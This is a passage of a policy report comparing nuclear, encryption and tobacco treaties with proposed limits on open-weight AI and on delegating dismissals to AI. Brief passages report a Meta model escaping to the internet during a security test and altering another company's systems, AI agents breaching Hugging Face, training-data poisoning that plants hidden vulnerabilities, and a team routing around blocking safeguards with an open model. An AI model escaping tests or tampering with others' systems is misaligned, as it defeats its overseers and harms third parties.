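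The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, made this a general bargain. According to a summary by Bhutan's Office of the Attorney General, *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), members without nuclear weapons promise not to make or receive any, and place all their peaceful nuclear material under IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. In return, all members must help with the exchange of equipment, materials and scientific information. Under Article IV, peaceful nuclear energy is an "inalienable right" of every member (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*).

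The NPT's terms reflect what each group wanted to protect. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons, and they accept inspections only voluntarily. Countries with reactor industries kept their export markets, as long as their customers accepted safeguards. Countries without weapons got a promise of technology and a clause that inspections should not hamper their economic development. The NPT therefore resembles a use-and-release agreement in which release stays legal under certain conditions.

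Reported compliance with nuclear safeguards looks good. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* (Nuclear Engineering International) reports that the agency reached a conclusion about 175 of those states. The other 15 had outdated agreements that limit what inspectors can check and were meant for countries with very little nuclear material. Energy Jobline (2025) reports that three more NPT members had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, although the treaty requires one within 18 months of the start of negotiations.

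These figures don't show how many countries the treaty restrained, because most members had no weapons programme to give up and may have promised only what they would have done anyway. The record is worse among countries that wanted a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

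Iran stayed in the treaty but hid some of its work. NonPro Archive (2025) summarises a report in which the IAEA found signs of an undeclared nuclear programme lasting until the early 2000s and complained that Iran had cleaned up sites and excluded experienced inspectors. After military attacks on Iranian facilities in June 2025, inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites. In November the IAEA's director general was still asking for access to the damaged sites and to Iran's stocks of enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025). The agency knew roughly how much uranium it had to account for but could not confirm what had happened to it.

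Inspectors can do this because nuclear material is countable. The IAEA (2025) aims to detect within a month if a country diverts a "significant quantity" of highly enriched uranium. That quantity contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly enough for a bomb. A supplier also keeps some control after a sale, because a reactor eventually needs more fuel.

Model weights have neither property. An inspector who finds a copy of Kimi K3 on a company's server learns nothing about how many other copies exist, and Moonshot cannot disable any of them.

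Centrifuge designs are the part of nuclear technology most like model weights, and they spread. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan took designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. But a government with the designs still needed uranium, specialised parts and years of work, which gave other countries a chance to notice.

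Computing power is AI's nearest equivalent to uranium. Counting chips could help enforce a broad cap on delegation, but not a rule on dismissals, for the reasons given earlier.

### Encryption: an exemption for published software

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. For much of the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Its stated reason, still in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Encryption items*, was that people abroad could use secrecy to harm American security, foreign policy and law enforcement. Companies could more easily export weaker products, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for an intelligence agency to try them all.

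The same government wanted American companies to lead in online commerce. This was difficult if foreign customers thought spies could read their bank details. Companies in other countries were free to sell them more secure products.

In January 2000, the Commerce Department relaxed its encryption export controls through the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to private customers abroad, usually after a technical review. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence, except for ordinary retail products.

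Published source code, the human-readable form of a program, was regulated much more lightly. A developer who did not demand a fee or royalty for commercial products based on the code only had to email the bureau a copy or the web address by the time of export. The bureau did not review the code, and people who downloaded it did not have to notify anyone. Foreign companies did not need a review for products they built with it.

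The United States still banned exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, but the bureau decided that posting code online did not count as knowingly exporting it there. A company could therefore post its encryption source code where a buyer in Tehran could download it, even though it could not knowingly sell that buyer the program. China's 2026 draft, which excludes technology already published and favours publication over private sales, has a similar effect.

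The bureau said the change would give American companies new opportunities to sell abroad. Some of these companies worried that the European Union would let encryption move freely among its members, and the bureau promised to keep American exporters from being at a disadvantage. This resembles the third-state problem in the theoretical example, where one country's releases make it pointless for others to hold back.

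American courts also put pressure on the government. In May 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that the controls violated the free-speech rights of the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish his source code. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government still had reason to fear losing. It is hard to say whether legal or commercial pressure contributed more to the exemption.

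That October, a rule in the Federal Register (2000) extended the exemption to free programs compiled from the exempt code. Two years later the bureau, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), let companies export mass-market encryption with longer keys to most destinations without a licence after a 30-day review. The bureau's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed published mass-market programs from export control because anybody could already download them. Controls on other encryption remain, and the bureau was still amending them in 2021.

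This exemption also has an international version. Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, about 40 countries, including the United States but not China, coordinate their export controls on weapons and sensitive technology. According to Privacy International's *Open-source software*, the group's control list exempts encryption software that is "in the public domain", which broadly means anyone can obtain it without restriction.

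Each member applies the list through its own laws, and the results varied after a revision in December 1998. The GNU Project's *The Wassenaar Arrangement* collected reports that Finland expected no change for published software, that Danish officials had told someone to stop offering the encryption program PGP for download, and that Australia had altered the exemption and banned exports of free encryption software. The Danish and Australian reports are second-hand, but if they are right, an exemption in an international text does not guarantee that people can publish exempt software in every member country.

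Compliance is hard to judge because the exemption legalised much of what officials had tried to prevent. The paperwork was light. The bureau expected a source-code notification to take five minutes, and estimated that all its commercial encryption paperwork would take 692 hours a year, about a third of one employee's working time. Officials could still review some private sales, but they had largely given up trying to keep strong encryption from foreigners.

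Release limits may work better for AI than the comparison with encryption suggests. A good programmer almost anywhere could write strong encryption from published mathematics, so American restraint mainly helped foreign competitors. Far fewer companies can train a model close to the frontier. Models also become outdated faster than ciphers. The cipher the US government selected as its new standard in 2000 is still secure, while a model from two years ago is well behind the best ones.

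The controls also restricted exports of encryption, not its domestic use, so an exemption for published software removed much of their effect. A similar exemption would do less to weaken a limit on use, such as the dismissal rule.

### Tobacco: a signature without much compliance

China's government owns China National Tobacco Corporation (China Tobacco), which makes nearly all of the country's cigarettes. The legal database Tobacco Control Laws lists securing state revenue among the purposes of the 1991 law on the tobacco monopoly. China Tobacco shares its leaders, staff and offices with its regulator, the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, according to The Examination's *Cheap cigarettes, misleading marketing and interference by a tobacco monopoly* (2023).

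NDTV, citing a New York Times report, says the company generated $244 billion in profits and taxes in 2025, about 7% of government revenue. Some cities depend on it far more. The South Korean newspaper Herald Business reports that tobacco taxes provided over half of Kunming's budget in 2024.

China nevertheless signed the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003 and ratified it in 2005. Members agree to restrict advertising, print health warnings on packets and protect people from smoke in indoor public places. The treaty also encourages tobacco taxes. Members report their own progress, and there are no inspectors like the IAEA's or fines for breaches.

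The Examination found that China Tobacco executives were on the team that negotiated the treaty for China. Some of the wording suits a reluctant member. Warnings "may" include pictures, and members must adopt smoke-free measures in areas of national jurisdiction "as determined by national law". Many countries negotiated these clauses, so the wording alone does not show that China Tobacco got what it wanted, though its influence is clearer in what happened afterwards.

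Under the treaty's guidelines, China should have made all indoor public places smoke-free by January 2011. The government published a draft national regulation in 2014 but did not adopt it, mostly because of opposition from the tobacco monopoly, according to *Subnational smoke-free laws in China*. Local officials faced the same opposition. In the city of Xinyu, the health authority wanted to ban smoking in some public places, but the tobacco authority proposed limiting the ban to primary and middle schools, according to Herald Business.

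Outside assessments rate China poorly. *Trends in Smoking Prevalence and Intensity between 2010 and 2018* notes that China was in the bottom fifth of countries for implementing the treaty in 2010. The Global Tobacco Index's *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* gives China 73 points out of 100, where higher means more interference, and reports that cigarette packets still carry only text warnings. Campaigners against the industry produce that index, but its claim about the warnings is easy to check.

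Cigarette sales in China rose 39% between 2003 and 2023, while sales in the rest of the world fell 26.4%, according to NDTV. *Smoking rate falls amid bans, awareness* (Wang, 2025), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports that the share of people who smoke fell nearly five points from 2010, to 23.2% in 2024. Both trends are possible if the remaining smokers buy more cigarettes. Sales are the better measure of what the state gave up, because its revenue depends on them.

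In *Effects of global and domestic tobacco control policies on cigarette consumption* (2019), Xu, Zhang and colleagues tried to separate the treaty's effect from that of China's own policies. They used monthly cigarette sales per person from January 2000 to June 2017, adjusted for economic growth, to estimate how much each measure changed consumption.

| Measure | Start | Estimated additional change in consumption |
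|---|---|---|
| Treaty takes effect in China | January 2006 | −0.25% |
| Tax rise that the government did not allow to reach retail prices | May 2009 | −1.29% |
| Bans on buying cigarettes with public money and on officials smoking in public | November and December 2013 | −4.97% |
| Tax rise that increased retail prices by about 10% | May 2015 | −10.03% |

The first row may understate the treaty's influence, because ratification gave Chinese health campaigners a legal and moral argument for later measures. The last figure may also include the effect of smoke-free rules that the Beijing city government passed in the same month as the tax rise. Even so, the much larger drops after 2013 suggest that China could reduce smoking when its leaders wanted to, and that they had mostly chosen not to before then.

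Researchers disagree about whether the treaty worked elsewhere. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) studied cigarette consumption in 71 countries and found no evidence that the treaty had sped up the global decline. *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) studied 170 countries, excluding China, and found that smoking among people under 25 was 7.5% lower ten years after ratification than earlier trends had implied.

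Hoffman and colleagues found that consumption in rich countries fell faster than expected, while Paraje and colleagues found that the decline in youth smoking in those countries slowed. The two studies measured different things.

Neither study found encouraging results for China. Paraje and colleagues analysed China separately and found that smoking among under-25s rose from 10.7% in the year of ratification to 13.1% a decade later, while it fell from 12.5% to 11.2% in the other 170 countries.

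The problem in China seems to be less that the state owns the tobacco company than that the company's managers help decide how strictly to regulate it. State ownership may contribute, since a separate investigation by The Examination found that sales also rose between 2018 and 2023 in Egypt and Laos, where state companies dominate too. But the same article cites research showing that cigarette consumption boomed in several former Soviet countries after they privatised their monopolies without effective tobacco laws.

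Open weights give Beijing a weaker reason to ignore a treaty than tobacco does. They bring in far less than tobacco's $244 billion a year, and the ministries that would enforce a limit on AI do not own Alibaba or DeepSeek. Foreign governments also have more reason to complain about weak compliance, because firms everywhere can download Chinese models. *Trends in Smoking Prevalence and Intensity* notes that China exports only about 1% of its cigarettes, so most of the harm from weak compliance with the tobacco treaty falls on Chinese citizens.

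China's drive to get businesses to adopt AI is the closer parallel to tobacco. Officials who have to meet the State Council's adoption targets would have a strong reason to enforce a cap on delegating decisions to AI loosely.

### Which conditions produced each outcome

| Case | What happened to the promoted activity | Who checks compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Suppliers kept exporting, under safeguards | International inspectors | Most members comply, but a few determined states got around the limit |
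| Encryption | Publication became exempt | National export officials | The limit survived for some private sales |
| Tobacco | The monopoly kept selling | Each government | Weak compliance, with progress when leaders acted |

Three cases are too few to show which of their many differences mattered. They were chosen because they resemble the problem of open weights, so they leave out states that refused to sign anything. No state in these cases gave up an industry it had promoted, so they don't show what would persuade one to do so. The conditions that seem to explain each result are at best hypotheses about AI.

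The nuclear bargain depended on suppliers having something that other countries wanted and could not easily make. Suppliers could refuse a country that rejected inspections, and inspectors had physical material to count. A state that publishes its best weights gives up that leverage, because no country will open its companies to inspectors in exchange for a model it has already downloaded. The state could still offer its next model, or chips, which are scarce and much easier to count than copies of a model.

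The encryption exemption came about when the country's companies gained from exports, foreign developers could supply the same encryption, and nobody could recall what was already online. Published weights are just as hard to recall. The foreign supply of AI models is more limited than that of encryption was, but a competitor's model only has to be good enough for the job, as with the French models discussed earlier. If several countries can produce such models, negotiators will probably face the same pressure to exempt publication.

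Tobacco control failed in China for years because the body that profited from sales could obstruct the rules and no outside inspector could object. A use-only agreement on dismissals could fail in a similar way, since the workers it protects live in the country that has to enforce it and foreign governments would have little reason to check compliance. Much would depend on which agency enforced the rule. California's Labor Commissioner does not sell AI or have a target for its adoption. If another country assigned enforcement to the ministry responsible for spreading AI, its commitment would be less credible.

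Compliance can also improve long after a government signs. China's most effective tobacco measures came seven to nine years after the treaty took effect there, once new leaders supported them. Progress then slowed, partly because from 2015 Beijing cracked down on the foreign organisations that had paid for much of the anti-smoking work, according to NDTV. A delay that long would matter more for a limit on delegation, because firms that had automated their decisions for nearly a decade might no longer employ the managers who used to make them.

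## Proposals and expert judgement: agreements that might leave room for open weights

No state in the historical cases gave up an industry it had promoted, and most proposals for open-weight AI would require less than that. The proposals range from shared safety tests to a treaty that would end the training of large models. This section compares them using a hypothetical state whose developers publish models four months behind the best closed ones. Other governments ask that state to require that people, not AI, decide whether to dismiss workers. Most of the proposals address weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, so they may not help much in getting such a rule adopted or enforced.

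### Shared American and Chinese standards

Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper argued for joint rules in The Wire China in June 2026. They suggested starting with a "bilateral technical working group" of policy and technical experts. If that went well, it could lead to a "shared set of standards for high-risk open-weight models", and later to red lines for both open and closed models.

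They argue mainly that such standards would be unusually easy to check, because anyone can download and test an open model. Both countries already do some of this work. In 2025, China's internet regulator told developers of open models to look harder for security flaws, and a think tank with government ties tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

The design protects the open-model industry in both countries, partly from accidents involving its own models, because Loke and Casper expect a serious incident to cause a public backlash. They also warn that either government could use safety standards as a weapon, presumably by writing tests that the other country's models would fail.

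A more basic weakness is that foreigners can test a model only after it is published, when nobody can withdraw it. Earlier testing would require access to the developer's laboratory, which brings back the problem of trust. Some faults are also hard to find at any stage. The Manhattan Institute, a New York think tank, considers it "challenging if not impossible" to verify that an open model contains no malicious instructions. It cites research by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which 250 poisoned training documents were enough to plant a hidden vulnerability.

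### Scheduled release after an independent evaluation

American developers want legal protection to cooperate against theft and distillation of their models. Just Security reports that antitrust law is too unclear for company lawyers to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security. In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute proposed that companies claiming such protection be required to publish "capable open-weight versions" of their models at regular, announced times, provided that each model first passed an independent risk evaluation.

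This would protect the American interest in competing with Chinese models. According to the institute, developers choose those models partly because American releases are one-offs that nobody can plan around. By April 2026, Chinese companies' models handled over 45% of the weekly text on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) has a similar aim and calls on Washington to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

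The institute concedes that its target is narrow. The models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property. A company that didn't want antitrust protection would also have no obligation to the public.

Much would depend on the evaluator's powers and funding. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises another American framework in which the government's evaluator cannot block a release, and developers can go ahead if it misses a deadline. The main federal testing centre is also short of money. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, put its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

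Third Way, a Washington think tank, proposes mandatory independent evaluation of frontier models. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that open models need the same tests as closed ones. It cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version.

An evaluator looking for such behaviour would have no reason to fail a model for being good at ranking employees. But a trade could help with the dismissal rule. A government could, for instance, offer antitrust protection or cheap computing power to hosting companies that forbid automated dismissals in their contracts.

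### Thresholds and delays

A narrower approach is to restrict only the most capable models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) accepts open weights in general, but calls it irresponsible to publish models "capable of creating weapons of mass destruction". It calls for thorough testing and independent evaluation before the release of any model that might have such abilities. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) sorts models into tiers and bars open weights for Tier 3, the frontier, while preserving the benefits of openness for users of the lower tiers. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) recommended in 2024 that the federal government define which models need testing before their weights become widely available.

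A threshold lets a state go on publishing every model below it. A state that trails the frontier also gets some warning, because its developers can look at other companies' closed models to see which dangerous skills their own will probably have in about four months. But a threshold based on weapons would be a weak limit on delegating decisions to AI, because it would exempt nearly every model an employer might use to choose whom to dismiss.

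A fixed delay would cover harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and its effect would depend on when the delay begins. If the state's developers are four months behind the best closed models, a rule that open models stay six months behind would make them hold each model for two months. If they instead had to wait six months after finishing a model, they would publish it ten months behind.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models one use of such a delay, in which selected organisations get a model early so that they can protect their systems. This works only if they finish before public release and before adversaries obtain an equivalent model elsewhere. Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which adversaries find a substitute, and τ the length of the delay in years. If both times follow exponential distributions, the probability of success is

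μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95 a year. If defenders need three months on average, so that μ is 4, a four-month delay succeeds about 65% of the time and a one-year delay about 80%.

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other source. In Commey's baseline, a restriction delays ordinary defenders longer than sophisticated adversaries, because defenders need about 1.43 years on average to find a substitute and adversaries need about 1.05. But open release also helps opportunistic attackers who would otherwise have nothing, so the longer delay for defenders doesn't settle whether to publish. Commey compares four release policies and finds that each is best under some assumptions.

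Employers would probably find substitutes easily. If four other states each published an adequate model once a year on average, at independent times, an employer that wanted to evade the dismissal rule would wait three months on average, even if the state in the example never published again. Defenders can use a delay to repair their software, but no similar repair stops an employer from delegating a decision.

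A staged release might be more useful. According to SmarterX, the American company Thinking Machines Lab has proposed starting with access through a monitored API and widening it only as the evidence supports doing so, up to full release of the weights. During the monitored stage, the developer could at least count how many employers tried to automate dismissals.

### A treaty against new large models

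The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to prevent superintelligent AI until developers can build it safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that the United States and China would lead. Its central limits apply to training and research, so they would take effect before a developer could decide whether to publish a model's weights.

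Article IV bans "any training run exceeding the Strict Threshold", which is 10²⁴ operations, and further training of older models above 10²³. Any run above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Under Article VIII, governments "must not assist, encourage, or share prohibited research", including by publishing it.

The largest Chinese model released by October 2026 used about twenty times the Strict Threshold. The state in the example would therefore have to stop training its best models, not just stop publishing them. Scher and colleagues accept that people would keep using weights that are already public, because preventing this is not feasible, but they think governments could prevent large modifications. By the rule of thumb used earlier, an importer would need the two governments' approval to train Mistral Large 4 on more than 32 billion additional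 tokens, and would reach the limit for old models at about 320 billion.

The treaty would protect survival and each government's confidence that its rival is not secretly building superintelligence. It would require a correspondingly large sacrifice, and Scher and colleagues say that the political will for it does not yet exist. They also expect better methods to weaken any limit on computing power, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about two-thirds each year. The treaty would therefore restrict research as well.

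Though severe, the treaty would do little to enforce the dismissal rule. It would require any group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, so an employer could still run a very capable model on unmonitored machines. Even in monitored facilities, inspectors would mainly check that nobody was training a prohibited model, which Scher and colleagues consider much easier than checking what people do with an existing one.

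Governments could also use chip controls more modestly. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Scher and colleagues themselves suggest smaller first steps, including working with China on standards for open weights that might help someone build biological or other weapons of mass destruction. Loke and Casper propose something similar.

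### Parallel limits without a bargain

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think the US and China should not negotiate limits for now. They want experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, while each government adopts whatever rules it wants for its own reasons. They see the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons as a possible model. In their account, the two governments negotiated when and how to announce that control, not whether to keep it.

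They would leave export controls out of the talks and discuss open models only as a technical security problem. They expect Beijing to see any pressure to restrict open models as an attempt to hold back its AI industry. They also reject trading looser American chip controls for Chinese limits on open models.

This approach fully protects an open-weight strategy, and a state could require under its own law that a person decide any dismissal. It would work less well for a cap on all delegated work. A government that expected the cap to slow its companies would want some assurance that its rivals were adopting one too, and an exchange of testing methods would not provide it.

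The table applies the five approaches to the state in the example. The third row assumes that open models must stay six months behind the best closed ones.

| Approach | The state's developers | Its importing partners | Its labour inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared standards | Test for dangerous skills before publishing | Still receive weights, probably safer ones | Get no new evidence about employers |
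| Scheduled release | Pass an evaluation, then publish on known dates | Can plan around the next model | Face a steady supply of better models |
| Fixed delay | Hold each model for two months | Wait two months longer | Get two more months to prepare |
| Training treaty | Stop training their largest models | Keep old weights and adapt them within limits | Still face old models that can rank employees |
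| Parallel limits | Publish as before | See no change | Could learn from foreign inspectors if talks covered their work |

An inspector could not use any of these approaches to determine whether a manager or a machine decided to dismiss a driver. The first four apply to models, while the dismissal rule covers what employers do. The state would therefore need to pay for inspections under any of them. It could accept both shared standards and a domestic dismissal rule without giving up much of its open-weight strategy.

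### Concentrated power and irrevocable release

Supporters of open weights fear that restrictions would leave AI in the hands of a few companies or governments. The July letter from 32 companies and industry groups, posted by Microsoft (2026), says that relying only on closed models is not inherently safe because attackers can breach them. According to Xinhua, the letter also warns that concentrating advanced AI in a few closed models could create single points of failure and leave critical technology with a few providers.

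In July 2026, after AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, safeguards on frontier models blocked its team's requests for help in analysing the attack, according to the Manhattan Institute. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers.

Limits on delegation are meant to keep people in charge, but they could also concentrate power. If every employer had to use a closed service so that someone could monitor it, a few developers would see a large share of the world's personnel decisions and could change the terms for everyone at once. This would give those companies a great deal of control over employers.

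Those who want to restrict release can answer that governments can correct concentrated power later. A competition authority can break up a developer, and a regulator can order it to change its service. But *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a copy once someone has downloaded it. A limit that depends on developers' control therefore lasts only until somebody publishes a good enough model.

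Defenders of openness might reply that concentrated power can be permanent too. Scher and colleagues, who do not advocate open weights, warn that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. But open weights may spread power less than they seem to, because only a few companies can train the leading models, and the largest models need expensive chips to run. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that open release could increase or reduce market concentration.

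Which argument is stronger depends on the danger. For biological weapons, the fact that nobody can recall published weights seems decisive, because a single user might be able to start an epidemic. An employer that evades the dismissal rule harms its own workers, who can go to court, and the rule can still protect most other people. Some evasion therefore looks less serious than the risk of giving a few companies control over everyone's decisions.

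A temporary limit can still be worthwhile if states plan for its end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. It recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and would have the departing state give up or disable its larger groups of AI chips.

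Finke is writing about limits on training. Four months looks short for a limit on publishing weights, because a state that leaves can publish in one day everything it has held back, and rejoining would not recover any of it. Leaving a limit on use is easier to reverse, since the state can rejoin later and its companies can put managers back in charge.

### How likely experts think an agreement is

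Experts who have written about these agreements mostly expect slow progress. Lee and Hedlin think the United States and China will need a long time to reach binding agreements that each can verify. They point out that American and Chinese companies do not yet provide the information needed even for an incident-reporting channel. MacCarthy and Schonander say that red lines and restrictions on release might eventually enter the talks, but only after the two sides gradually rebuild some trust. These are the opinions of people who favour particular policies, not survey results.

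One forecast gives a probability, but for only part of one proposal. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the question *Will the US create an antitrust safe harbor for AI safety* showed a 41% chance of such a policy by 2028. Hardly anyone had traded on it, so the figure may reflect only one or two people's views. The question would also resolve to yes if Congress gave developers antitrust protection without asking for open-weight releases in return.

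Finke cites polls suggesting that the public in the United States and Britain may support limits on AI development, and notes that data for most other countries are sparse. Someone can want slower development without wanting a person to decide every dismissal, or the reverse. It would be more useful to forecast whether China and the United States will both accept a binding rule that reserves some civilian decisions for people, and separately whether they will agree to restrict the publication of weights.
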